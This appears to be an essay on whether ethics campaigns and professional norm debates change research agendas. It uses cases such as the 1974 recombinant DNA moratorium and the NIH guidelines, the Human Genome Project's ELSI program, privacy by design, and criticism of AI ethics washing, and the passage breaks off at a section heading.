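# Whether ethics campaigns and norm debates redirect technical research

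## What a research agenda is and how to tell that it has changed

A research agenda is the set of problems that a field's researchers choose to work on and the methods they use. People who object to a technology on ethical grounds often want to change the agenda behind it. Some campaign from outside the profession through protests, open letters or lobbying for a law. Others belong to the profession and argue with their colleagues about what its members ought to do, which is a norm debate. A campaign or norm debate redirects research when it leads researchers to change their problems or methods in ways they otherwise would not have. The change is only symbolic when wording, paperwork or public commitments change but the problems and methods stay the same.

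Scientists also change topics for many reasons unrelated to ethics, so it is hard to show that an ethics campaign redirected their research. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, note that studies of how scientists pick topics are scattered across several fields. The sociologists Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed the work on how policy shapes the content of science and concluded that it had established little. Most studies examined either the policy or the content, and few traced how one affected the other.

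### Who sets the agenda

The definition of a research agenda should include methods as well as topics. Schimank (2025), in *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?*, points out that a researcher who may ask any question but may not use the method that would answer it has lost part of the freedom to choose a topic. For example, a ban on certain animal experiments may make some questions impossible to answer, even though it doesn't forbid anyone from asking them.

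No single body sets the research agenda. Researchers develop preferences and skills from their student years on, and they look to their colleagues to judge which questions matter and which are too risky. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, gives most weight to these personal and peer influences, describing thousands of people following their own curiosity beneath the pressure from funders, governments and fashion. Computer scientists have worried more about that pressure. According to *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024), participants repeatedly discussed how industry and government money steers what academics treat as a valuable problem.

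Both descriptions can be true at once, because outside pressure affects a laboratory only through the people who work there. Gläser and Laudel report that observers of laboratories have repeatedly found that scientists keep a good deal of control over their problems and methods. Scientists adapt what a funder wants to the equipment and knowledge they already have, and often change it in the process.

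Schimank, writing about German professors, lists seven ways others can influence a scientist's agenda: regulation, moral pressure over what colleagues may say or study, time, money, publication opportunities, careers and reputation. Schimank judges that regulation and moral pressure have strong effects and target particular topics, but affect few fields. Money, careers and reputation affect nearly everyone but don't target particular topics. This limits ethics campaigners, who usually rely on regulation and moral pressure. Authorities can forbid a professor to do certain research, but they cannot order a professor to take up a problem. This is one sociologist's overview of the literature, not a measurement, and it covers only universities; a company can assign its engineers a different task.

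Ethical arguments can affect a project at several stages. A colleague's warning or the fear of condemnation can influence a researcher's choice of problem. Funders can invite work on a topic or refuse to pay for it. Laboratory rules can require consent from human subjects or containment measures. Journal and conference reviewers can object to the finished paper, and a regulator or employer can later set conditions on the release of a product.

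An ethical argument can change less about a research project the later it arrives. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ethics flags, which reviewers use to report ethical concerns about submissions, at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They note that by the time a reviewer sees a paper, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments.

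Early involvement does not guarantee lasting influence on research. Gläser and Laudel describe a 2014 study by Pittens and colleagues of patient groups that had helped to set research priorities. The groups strongly influenced the written programmes, but they had no part in carrying them out, and their priorities disappeared at that stage.

### Four attempts to change research

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and they usually copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. In February 1975, participants at an international meeting in Asilomar,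 California, discussed whether to end the pause, according to the published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). In the summer of 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set levels of containment, meaning measures that keep an experimental organism from escaping (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*).

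The Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence all human DNA, used part of its own budget to study its critics' concerns. James Watson, its first director at the NIH, announced in October 1988 that some of the money would go to research on the project's effects on society (Dolan, Lee and Cho, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, 2022). The resulting ELSI program (for ethical, legal and social implications) began in 1990, and since 1993 US law has reserved for such work at least 5% of the budget of the NIH's genome centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the set-aside at $23.53 million for fiscal 2023, and in May 2026 the institute proposed renewing the grants (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI)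 Research*, 2026). NHGRI describes the program's purpose as finding problems and working out solutions before new genetic knowledge entered health care. That purpose concerns the use of results, and it leaves open whether geneticists would also choose different research problems.

Privacy by design is the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. Cavoukian, the Canadian regulator who came up with the idea, dates it to the 1990s in *Privacy By Design*. Data protection authorities from around the world endorsed it in Jerusalem in October 2010, in the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010). The resolution sets out seven principles and invites regulators to encourage research on the subject, so the commissioners had researchers as well as engineers in mind. Article 25 of the European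 Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) then made "data protection by design and by default" a legal duty from 25 May 2018. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* explains that organisations may take cost and the state of the art into account when meeting this duty.

Responsible AI funding calls are the most recent of these efforts. In a funding call, a funder invites research proposals on a topic it has chosen. Dolan and colleagues list an earlier European example, in which the European Commission made "responsible research and innovation" a theme across its whole research programme, Horizon 2020, from 2013 to 2020. Calls specific to AI came soon after, such as the 2019 joint call by the US National Science Foundation and Amazon for proposals on fairness in AI. Funders use such calls to try to draw technical researchers towards work on harms like discrimination and, more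 recently, on the safety of capable systems.

### A scale of change

These efforts aimed at different things, and a single yes or no would hide that. A scale with four levels makes the answers comparable.

| Level | What the researchers alter | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Descriptions, stated limits, claims, commitments | Everything they do |
| Procedure | Consent, containment, access to data | How they get their results, and the problem |
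| Method | Data, materials, models, experiments, ways of testing | The problem |
| Choice of problem | The question itself | Perhaps only the team |

Suppose a university team trains a program to detect depression from the sound of a person's voice, using recorded calls to a crisis helpline. A critic objects that the callers never agreed to this, and that an insurer could use the program to screen customers. The team first responds by adding a paragraph to its paper that warns against misuse and says that only doctors should use the program. It changes nothing else, so the objection has affected only the paper's wording.

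When the critic persists, the team changes its procedure. It asks callers for consent, deletes the recordings of those who refuse, and moves the rest to a server that only named staff can open. The callers benefit, but the program learns from their calls exactly as before. Next the team changes its method. It stops using the helpline recordings, recruits volunteers, and redesigns the training to run on each volunteer's own phone, so that no recording leaves it. Finally, the team decides that a machine for spotting depressed strangers is a bad idea however carefully it treats its data. It chooses another problem and studies which ways of answering a helpline call lead people to seek treatment.

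The border between procedure and method is the hardest to draw. Procedure covers the conditions under which a team works, such as who has agreed, who has access and what could escape. Method is how the team gets from its materials to a result. Biological containment, in which researchers use a weakened bacterium that can hardly survive outside the laboratory, is hard to classify because the bacterium is part of the experiment. It counts as procedure unless the safer host forces researchers to do a different experiment, in which case it counts as method.

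Nishi and colleagues sort revised papers in nearly the same way, into no visible change, mainly rhetorical change, and changes to procedures, methods or both. They count a new procedure as a change in the research. An agenda consists of problems and methods, so adding a consent form is more than symbolic but does not by itself redirect the agenda. The scale does not rank changes by moral worth, since asking the callers for permission may do more good than switching to a harmless but pointless topic.

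Changes at the top level are also the hardest to see, because when a team abandons a project there is no second paper to compare with the first. Nishi and colleagues, who traced papers from one submission to the next, acknowledge that they may have missed such cases and so underestimated the effect of the flags.

### Three tests of redirection

To show that a debate redirected research, we need evidence that the research changed, that the debate came first and can be linked to the change, and that the change would not have happened anyway.

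Evidence that a research agenda has changed must show a change in the work itself, not just in how people describe it. Relabelled work is the most common false positive. Scientists who need money learn to describe the work they already planned in the funder's vocabulary, which Gläser and Laudel call window dressing. Broad labels make this easier. Gläser and Laudel cite a study which found that researchers in nanotechnology and synthetic biology remained strongly rooted in their old disciplines despite the shared name. They also cite a comparison of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national programmes meant to steer research towards innovation. The Dutch had spare funds and used the programmes to expand their specialties in the directions the government wanted. The Canadians seem to have used the new money to continue their existing work. A count of grants would have shown money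 for the chosen priorities in both countries.

Counting papers that contain a relevant keyword therefore reveals little about whether a research agenda has changed. Someone has to compare the methods or question the researchers in detail about what they did. This takes so long that such studies cover only a few laboratories, while studies of whole countries rely on publication counts. Gläser and Laudel regard this as the central difficulty of their field.

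The second test is whether the change came after the debate and whether evidence connects the two. A change that follows a debate may have another cause, and sometimes changes in research influence the debate instead. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examines the limits that the US government placed in 2001 on federal money for embryonic stem cell research. It explains that an unexpected policy is easier to study than an expected one. If scientists anticipate a rule, an observer cannot tell whether they changed because of it or whether their changing behaviour was a sign that the rule was coming.

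Letters, committee minutes, grant conditions, and reviewers' objections with the authors' replies help show why research changed. Nishi and colleagues note that comparing two versions of a paper shows what its authors changed but not why, so they also read complete review histories for 25 cases and interviewed authors. But researchers asked directly in an interview whether a rule changed their work will offer a personal theory of its influence, which Gläser and Laudel rightly treat as weak evidence of the influence itself.

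The last test requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the campaign, rule or funding call. Without one, a trend already under way can be mistaken for an effect, as in a well-known case from Spain. In 1989 Spain began to pay academics more if they published enough articles in international journals. The number of such articles rose sharply, and Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues credited the bonus. Gläser and Laudel recount that Osuna and colleagues later found a similar rise among researchers whom the bonus did not cover. Similarly, Norway introduced a publication indicator in 2004, but the main growth in its articles in a leading international database had come earlier.

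A comparison group of this kind is the best remedy where one exists. For a single event such as the 1974 letter, we cannot observe what would have happened without it, and the substitutes are rougher: countries that had no such rule, neighbouring fields, or plans that researchers had already made. Berg and colleagues wrote that several groups were planning to join DNA from viral, animal and bacterial sources, which is useful evidence of where the work was heading. Schimank observes, however, that many parties influence a scientist's agenda at once without coordinating, and that even in hindsight it is seldom clear what happened and why.

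A topic can grow after a campaign or a funding call even if no researchers changed their minds, because the money may attract people who already cared about the topic. Furman and colleagues distinguish this selection effect from a treatment effect, in which the money changes what people do.

There are good reasons to suspect selection. Martialay's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports on an analysis of 14,715 physicists in which few moved away from their original research focus, and those who did moved gradually. Grant panels favour applicants with a record in the topic, and moving an established scientist to a new one is expensive enough that economists have tried to estimate the cost. Beginners move more easily, often without much conviction. *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a blog post by the former physicist 4gravitons, describes young researchers who apply for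 whatever jobs fit their skills and contacts, and for whom interest in the topic matters much less.

Newcomers can redirect a field even if no established scientist is persuaded. If a funding call creates posts, and the people who fill them would otherwise have worked on something else, the field's agenda has changed. If they would have studied the same harms in a philosophy or law department, the topic has only moved between departments.

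## Three answers to the question

Scholars and scientists give three answers. Some think ethical debate does redirect research, especially when it starts early and researchers take part. Others think it mainly produces symbols, such as principles, committees and forms, which can shield research from outside control. A third group thinks money, law and technical opportunity steer research, and that debate matters only when it changes one of them.

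### Debate redirects research

Scientists who defend self-governance argue that researchers see a danger first and can act on it fastest. A legislature may need years to learn that an experiment is possible, while the researchers planning it can postpone it immediately. Their standard example is the recombinant DNA letter of July 1974, which had no legal force. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Paul Berg, the letter's first signatory, argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out as early as possible, with the wider public, how to regulate a new technology, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate the field.

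Shared norms also have a practical advantage over outside rules, because colleagues see a laboratory's work every day, while an inspector visits only occasionally. Schimank counts moral pressure among the few strong influences on particular topics. However, Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation after Asilomar secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

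The responsible innovation school also wants to act early, but with outsiders involved. Its argument about timing goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can change a new technology easily, because nobody has yet built factories, careers or habits around it. But nobody knows what effects it will have, so nobody can say what to change. Collingridge recalled a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and traffic became the obvious problems, whole cities depended on cars. Critics who wait for proof of harm will therefore get it when the technology is too hard to change.

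Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) offers a way to steer research before that proof exists. Its framework has four parts. Anticipation means that researchers think through possible effects without claiming to predict them. Reflexivity means that they examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means that they bring in other people's views while there is still something to decide. Responsiveness means that they change course based on what they learn. Only responsiveness requires the research to change. A team could do the other three and then run exactly the experiments it had planned.

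Stilgoe and colleagues developed the framework partly alongside SPICE, one of Britain's first major research projects on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming. SPICE planned an outdoor test of a balloon and hose, a small version of equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *Responsible innovation*, the University of Exeter's account of its professor Richard Owen's influence, describes how Owen helped the research councils use the framework to guide decisions on the project. The SPICE team then decided against the test and turned to public discussion of geoengineering.

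If that account is right, a debate led researchers to drop an experiment before it had hurt anyone, which is a much larger effect than added paperwork. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. A university describing its own impact has a reason to claim credit, and Matthew Watson, who led the project, also cited a patent dispute when the team cancelled the test in 2012. Together, the debate and the patent dispute stopped one experiment, while the team continued its laboratory work on particles and its climate modelling.

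### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University tested the first answer more directly by putting social scientists inside laboratories and recording what changed. The work was partly a response to a 2003 US law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. The law called for research on societal concerns that, in the words Fisher quotes, "influences the direction of ongoing nanotechnology research and development". Scholars who only comment on science from outside, as critics said the ELSI program did, seemed unlikely to have that influence.

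Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham named the alternative midstream modulation in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*. Midstream is the stage after funders have chosen the goals and before anyone has a product to regulate, when researchers make many small decisions about materials, equipment and tests. Fisher first tried the approach over 33 months in an engineering laboratory. The aim was to make researchers aware that they could decide differently, without pushing them to do so. According to a summary of the study in *Nanotechnology and Society*, one researcher still changed several decisions, and the conversations did not hamper the research.

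*STIR Annual Report* (Fisher and Guston 2012) describes a larger project that followed, called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories in similar fields but different places, for a total of 20 laboratories on three continents. Each student regularly took researchers through a set exercise in which the researchers described a decision in their current work, the considerations that affected it and the available alternatives. Over repeated sessions, researchers tended to name more considerations, including environmental and public ones, and to see alternatives that they had overlooked or thought unworkable.

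Many researchers at first denied that they had anything to decide. A laboratory director told Shannon Conley, who studied genetics laboratories in Canada and Britain, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of an exercise, another participant in the study said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

Most of the practical changes were procedural. After Daan Schuurbiers asked critical questions about safety in a presentation, several people in the laboratory began wearing lab coats again. An environmental engineering researcher told Bastien Miorin that discussing the disposal of nanomaterials was "a waste of time". Soon afterwards the same researcher stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting on whether they were hazardous waste, which the group could not settle. Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

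Two cases came closer to changing the research agenda. Paul Ellwood followed a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The researcher switched from the wet part of the wash to the dry part, an idea that had come up in an earlier session of the exercise. This changed the method, but for an ordinary scientific reason, since the wet tests had found no particles sticking and the dry tests were revealing. In an American laboratory, Federica Lucivero pointed out that the group was justifying its long-term work with two contradictory visions. The director went only as far as suggesting that the time to reconsider the research agenda might be approaching.

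Eighteen months after one of Schuurbiers's placements, the laboratory's director reported that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought changes lasted only if they related to the graduate student's own motives for doing the research.

Critics of the first answer can cite that remark to argue that if researchers keep only the changes that suit their existing aims, debate refines the work without changing its direction. The people who ran the project also wrote the report, and they could study only laboratories that had agreed to let a visitor in. Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without one.

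Defenders can answer that a field's direction is largely the sum of small decisions, and that researchers who believe they make no decisions have no reason to decide differently. They can add that a student who visits for some weeks could hardly overturn a grant that runs for years. That is fair, and it limits what the placements can prove. Laboratories can respond to ethical questions without being forced to, and in these placements they mostly responded by changing their procedures.

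### Debate changes the symbols

Organisation theory offers one reason why an ethical debate might not change the core of the work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Meeting these expectations brings trust, money and a better chance of survival. But the expectations are general and often clash with an organisation's particular work, so enforcing every policy would make it work badly, while dropping the policies would lose it support. Organisations respond by decoupling policy from practice, which means that managers keep the policy in full view, let people get on with the work, and avoid checking whether the work follows the policy.

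In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try not to look at cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this because accepting a credential is easier than inspecting what lies behind it. The theory should apply especially strongly to laboratories, since Meyer and Rowan put research and development units among the organisations whose output is hardest to appraise.

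Suppose a university faces criticism over a line of research and founds an ethics committee. The committee asks every project for a two-page statement and files it, but nobody compares the statements with the experiments. The critics have won a visible change to the organisation, but the research agenda is the same as before. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan say that the good faith in such organisations "is in no way fraudulent", and that people who commit themselves to the façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it.

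The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how symbols of this kind can change what a law means. Dobbin's *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* reviews her book *Working Law* (2016), which examines American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act outlawed discrimination at work but left open what employers had to do about it. Personnel managers and consultants responded with training courses, grievance procedures and annual ratings, and exaggerated the legal risk to get firms to adopt them. Employers' lawyers then presented the procedures in court as evidence of good intentions. Judges at first only mentioned them and later treated them as relevant. In two decisions of 1998 the Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as a defence in harassment cases, after which a judge could confirm that a procedure existed and inquire no further. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity,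 because the organisations under a law help to decide what counts as obeying it.

Edelman had good evidence for the American case. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies first became symbols of compliance inside organisations, then influenced how judges understood compliance. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, which Edelman also co-wrote, analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions to study what happens when judges infer fair treatment from procedures without seriously examining them. Dobbin calls the book's evidence overwhelming. On this account, a company that promotes men at twice the rate of women can still satisfy a court if it mandates diversity training and records its annual ratings.

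Scholars have since applied the theory to fields as different as insider trading and restaurant hygiene. Dobbin adds the example of accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed a law against accounting fraud, and companies responded with ethics codes that consultants wrote to a standard pattern and that had no force. In each case, the law states a broad principle without saying what counts as compliance. Ethical demands on researchers are often at least as broad.

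Symbols could also do harm. Edelman asks whether workers might be better off if the 1964 Act had failed, because activists might have kept fighting for a stronger one. Similarly, an ethics programme might satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded an enforceable rule. This part of the argument remains conjecture, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the Act had failed.

Critics accuse AI companies of "ethics washing", which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. On this view, a company has good reason to talk about biased algorithms and the conscience of individual engineers because both subjects draw attention away from its power and profits. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, argued in December 2019 that technology companies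 had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, reviews academic literature that describes companies publishing values and principles while product plans, release cycles and partnerships determine their decisions.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as a member of the 52-person expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* recounts that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were at first assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, and organised several workshops to draw them up. By March 2019 Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, slides for a panel at the European Parliament, reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained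 and that industry strongly dominated the text. The Commission released the guidelines in April, and Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, called them ethical whitewashing. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages cut from the final version, shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and agreed with the accusation that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time.

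Yet Metzinger, in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted, called the guidelines both a compromise "of which I am not proud" and the best in the world on the subject. A weakness of the symbolic view is that guidelines that start as symbols can gain force later. Metzinger's list of red lines had included social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens by their behaviour, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of it. It is hard to say whether the argument over the guidelines helped bring about the ban. Even if it did, this would not count as redirecting research, because the ban applies only to the sale and use of AI systems.

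Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing all talk of ethics as a corporate trick, which discards a useful method of inquiry. People can use moral philosophy to compare self-regulation with law and may find either inadequate, so using it does not mean endorsing self-regulation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, describes ethics washing as a gap between principles and daily practice, so publishing a principle neither proves nor disproves it. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman, argues that managers' interpretations of a law are not always bad for the people it protects.

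Holders of the symbolic view can accept all of this. They claim that when a demand is vague and nobody inspects the work, paperwork usually multiplies while research problems and methods stay the same. The harder question for them is whether evidence about employers applies to scientists. An employer may want only to keep promoting people as before. But some scientists worry about their own experiments, as Berg's group did, and they may act on an ethics policy that an indifferent colleague would file away and ignore.

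### Money, law and technical opportunity do the steering

The third answer descends from the belief that each field follows its own logic. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi set out this belief in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, each choosing the next piece after seeing which pieces the others have fitted, and argued that no planner could assign the pieces better. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. On this view, an ethics campaign, like any other outside authority, can stop a line of work but cannot pick a better one.

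A version of the same belief is common in machine learning. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) reject this belief, which they describe as a view of the scientist's role in which the job is to build general models that match or surpass human abilities, success means computational performance, and social questions belong to somebody else. They observe that papers at the leading conferences still tend to rely on benchmark scores alone, even in applied tracks. A researcher who sees the job this way can fully agree with an ethics campaign without changing their research.

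Kou and colleagues also supply the objection. Researchers often promise social benefits in supposedly technical papers, and those promises help them win funding and influence. Researchers who use social claims to justify a project cannot consistently treat social criticism of it as irrelevant. Success in a field is defined partly by convention, and conventions can change. Polanyi's defenders could reply that they will change only when researchers find a better puzzle.

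Research also depends on the available tools. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that some ideas win because they suit the hardware and software of their time. Neural networks, the basis of most current AI, benefited enormously when researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games, could train them quickly. That discovery changed the whole field's agenda, and ethical debate played no part in it.

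Funding redirects research slowly. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimates that even a small change in a scientist's direction takes substantial funding. This suggests that a campaign offering no money would redirect very few scientists. Law works faster because it can ban a method overnight.

Inside companies, competition may influence research more than ethics campaigns or norm debates do. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that when companies race to release products, ethics teams formally remain but lose the time and authority to change decisions. Frimpong calls this ethics suppression and separates it from ethics washing because it can happen without managers intending to deceive anyone. The study relies on company documents, public statements and reports about governance problems, so it can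 show a pattern consistent with competitive pressure but not how much of that pattern competition caused.

Together, these claims imply that campaigners redirect research only if they persuade a legislature to pass a law or a funder to provide money, or if someone builds a tool that makes the ethical option easier. The 2001 US limits on embryonic stem cell research fit this pattern, since moral objections to destroying embryos affected laboratories through a rule about federal funding.

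But the same case also provides the best objection to the third answer. The rule existed because people had argued about embryos. If arguments influence politicians and politicians influence laboratories, then the debate did redirect research, though indirectly. A theory that attributes every success of a debate to money or law can't be proved wrong.

The view that norm debates redirect research only through budgets, laws or tools can be tested, because it implies that a debate that changes none of these should leave problems and methods as they were. The 1974 letter is a difficult case for this view, since its signatories could not punish anyone who ignored it. They did, however, ask the director of the NIH, which funded much of American biology, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines, so readers could reasonably have expected rules to follow. The signatories also included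 some of the best-known molecular biologists of the time, and few young scientists would have wanted to defy them in public. But reputation is neither money nor law, and counting it as another influence on research would concede much of the case for self-governance.

### The facts in dispute

All sides can accept that a ban can stop some work and that some ethics committees do nothing. Their disagreement depends on six questions of fact.

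1. Did rules change experiments, or only delay them? Defenders of self-governance expect the recombinant DNA guidelines to have led biologists to different experiments. A sceptic expects the same experiments a few years late. A delay can prevent an accident, but once it ends the problems and methods are what they would have been.

2. Can a program that runs beside the science reach it? ELSI grants paid for a separate body of research. Decoupling predicts that separation of this kind will keep criticism away from the bench, and Fisher designed the placements on much the same suspicion. If ELSI research nonetheless altered what geneticists did, both were too pessimistic.

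3. Can a value become a technical problem? Privacy is the best test. If computer scientists can define it precisely enough to prove theorems about it, a field can take it up by its own logic, with no need for anyone to enforce it, and even Polanyi would have had nothing to object to. Those who suspect symbolism will ask what the definition leaves out, and whether companies adopt it where it costs them something.

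4. Does money convert researchers? A funding call may instead pay people who would have done the work anyway. The third answer needs conversion to be possible at some price, since money could not steer research otherwise.

5. Do changes go beyond wording? Because conferences keep successive versions of papers, this is the point on which the symbolic view is easiest to check.

6. When someone restricts a line of work, does it stop or move? Researchers who lose one source of money may find another, go to a different country or take a job in a company. A restriction might then redirect a laboratory and leave the field's agenda intact. The first answer suffers if most restricted work moves. So does the third, because a law or a budget that merely relocates research is not steering it.

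## Did the recombinant DNA guidelines change which experiments were done?

The debate over recombinant DNA first stopped an experiment in 1971, three years before Paul Berg and his colleagues published their letter. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course on Long Island, the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people and telephoned Berg to object. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes a 1977 interview in which Mertz recalled already holding "the radical point of view" that scientists should not develop genetic engineering. She gave up the plan, and Berg, who at first saw no real danger,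 suspended the work that winter.

Mertz went on to study SV40 by other means. In 1972, she and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces from any two organisms will join easily. She used it to join viral and bacterial DNA, then sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. This is a clear case of redirection because she had planned an experiment, dropped it after the objection, and linked the two herself.

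Worry about hazards redirected one student and one laboratory, and affected who first copied an animal gene in bacteria and which gene it was, but it did not prevent the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used sticky ends to put joined DNA into *E. coli*. They avoided tumour viruses by working with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. John Morrow, one of Berg's students, then joined them to copy frog DNA in bacteria, choosing it partly because it seemed much less likely to raise safety concerns.

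### From the letter to the guidelines

Boyer described the plasmid work at a research conference in June 1973. The participants took only about half an hour to vote to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the problem, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published the July 1974 letter asking scientists to postpone only two types of experiment. The letter advised them merely to weigh carefully any plan to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, so experiments like Morrow's could continue.

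The moratorium lasted seven months. The National Library of Medicine calls it universally observed, although nobody inspected laboratories to make sure.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Connecticut Public (2025) that most of them were preoccupied with how exciting the experiments would be. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, heckled that nobody could measure the risks. The participants still voted for rules. The historian of science Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks they did so because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher. If so, the vote was partly a response to the threat of law, as well as to ethical concern.

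The participants agreed that the more dangerous an experiment was estimated to be, the stricter its containment should be. The next day, an advisory committee that the NIH had set up in response to the letter met for the first time, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by Bernard Talbot, an NIH official. The committee debated three drafts of the guidelines over the following year. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, issued the final version on 23 June 1976.

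### How the guidelines worked

Some experiments were off limits altogether. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out six kinds that the NIH told researchers to defer:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, such as Lassa virus;
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum;
- making a plant disease more severe or able to infect more species;
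- releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could spoil a treatment;
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the committee agreed to an exception.

Researchers could do any other experiment if they used enough containment and could not easily get the same knowledge by conventional methods. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain steps. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the rest of the building so that air flowed inward. In a P4 laboratory, researchers worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets and showered before leaving, as people do when handling the deadliest known germs.

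Biological containment had three levels, named after K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s. After decades in laboratories, K-12 was poorly suited to the human bowel, and using it with suitable carrier DNA counted as EK1. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or its carrier DNA so much that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people. Physical and biological containment backed each other up. If a worker accidentally carried bacteria home from a P3 laboratory, the weakened strain would probably die.

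The advisory committee set the first containment levels high because nobody knew the risks, and it expected to lower them as evidence came in. It began with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976, at its own suggestion, it added two laymen, a professor of government and a bioethicist.

The guidelines were not law, but researchers who broke them could lose funding. Applicants for NIH grants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments and describe the containment, and a biohazard committee at their institution had to certify the facilities. Grant reviewers then checked the applicant's judgement. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original version bound only research supported by the NIH. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for their own grantees, but private companies remained free to ignore them.

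Congress considered closing that gap. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It referred the question to a board whose members included a heating-oil dealer, a hospital nurse and a social worker. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH rules with a few additions.

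### Copying a rat gene in 1976 and in 1980

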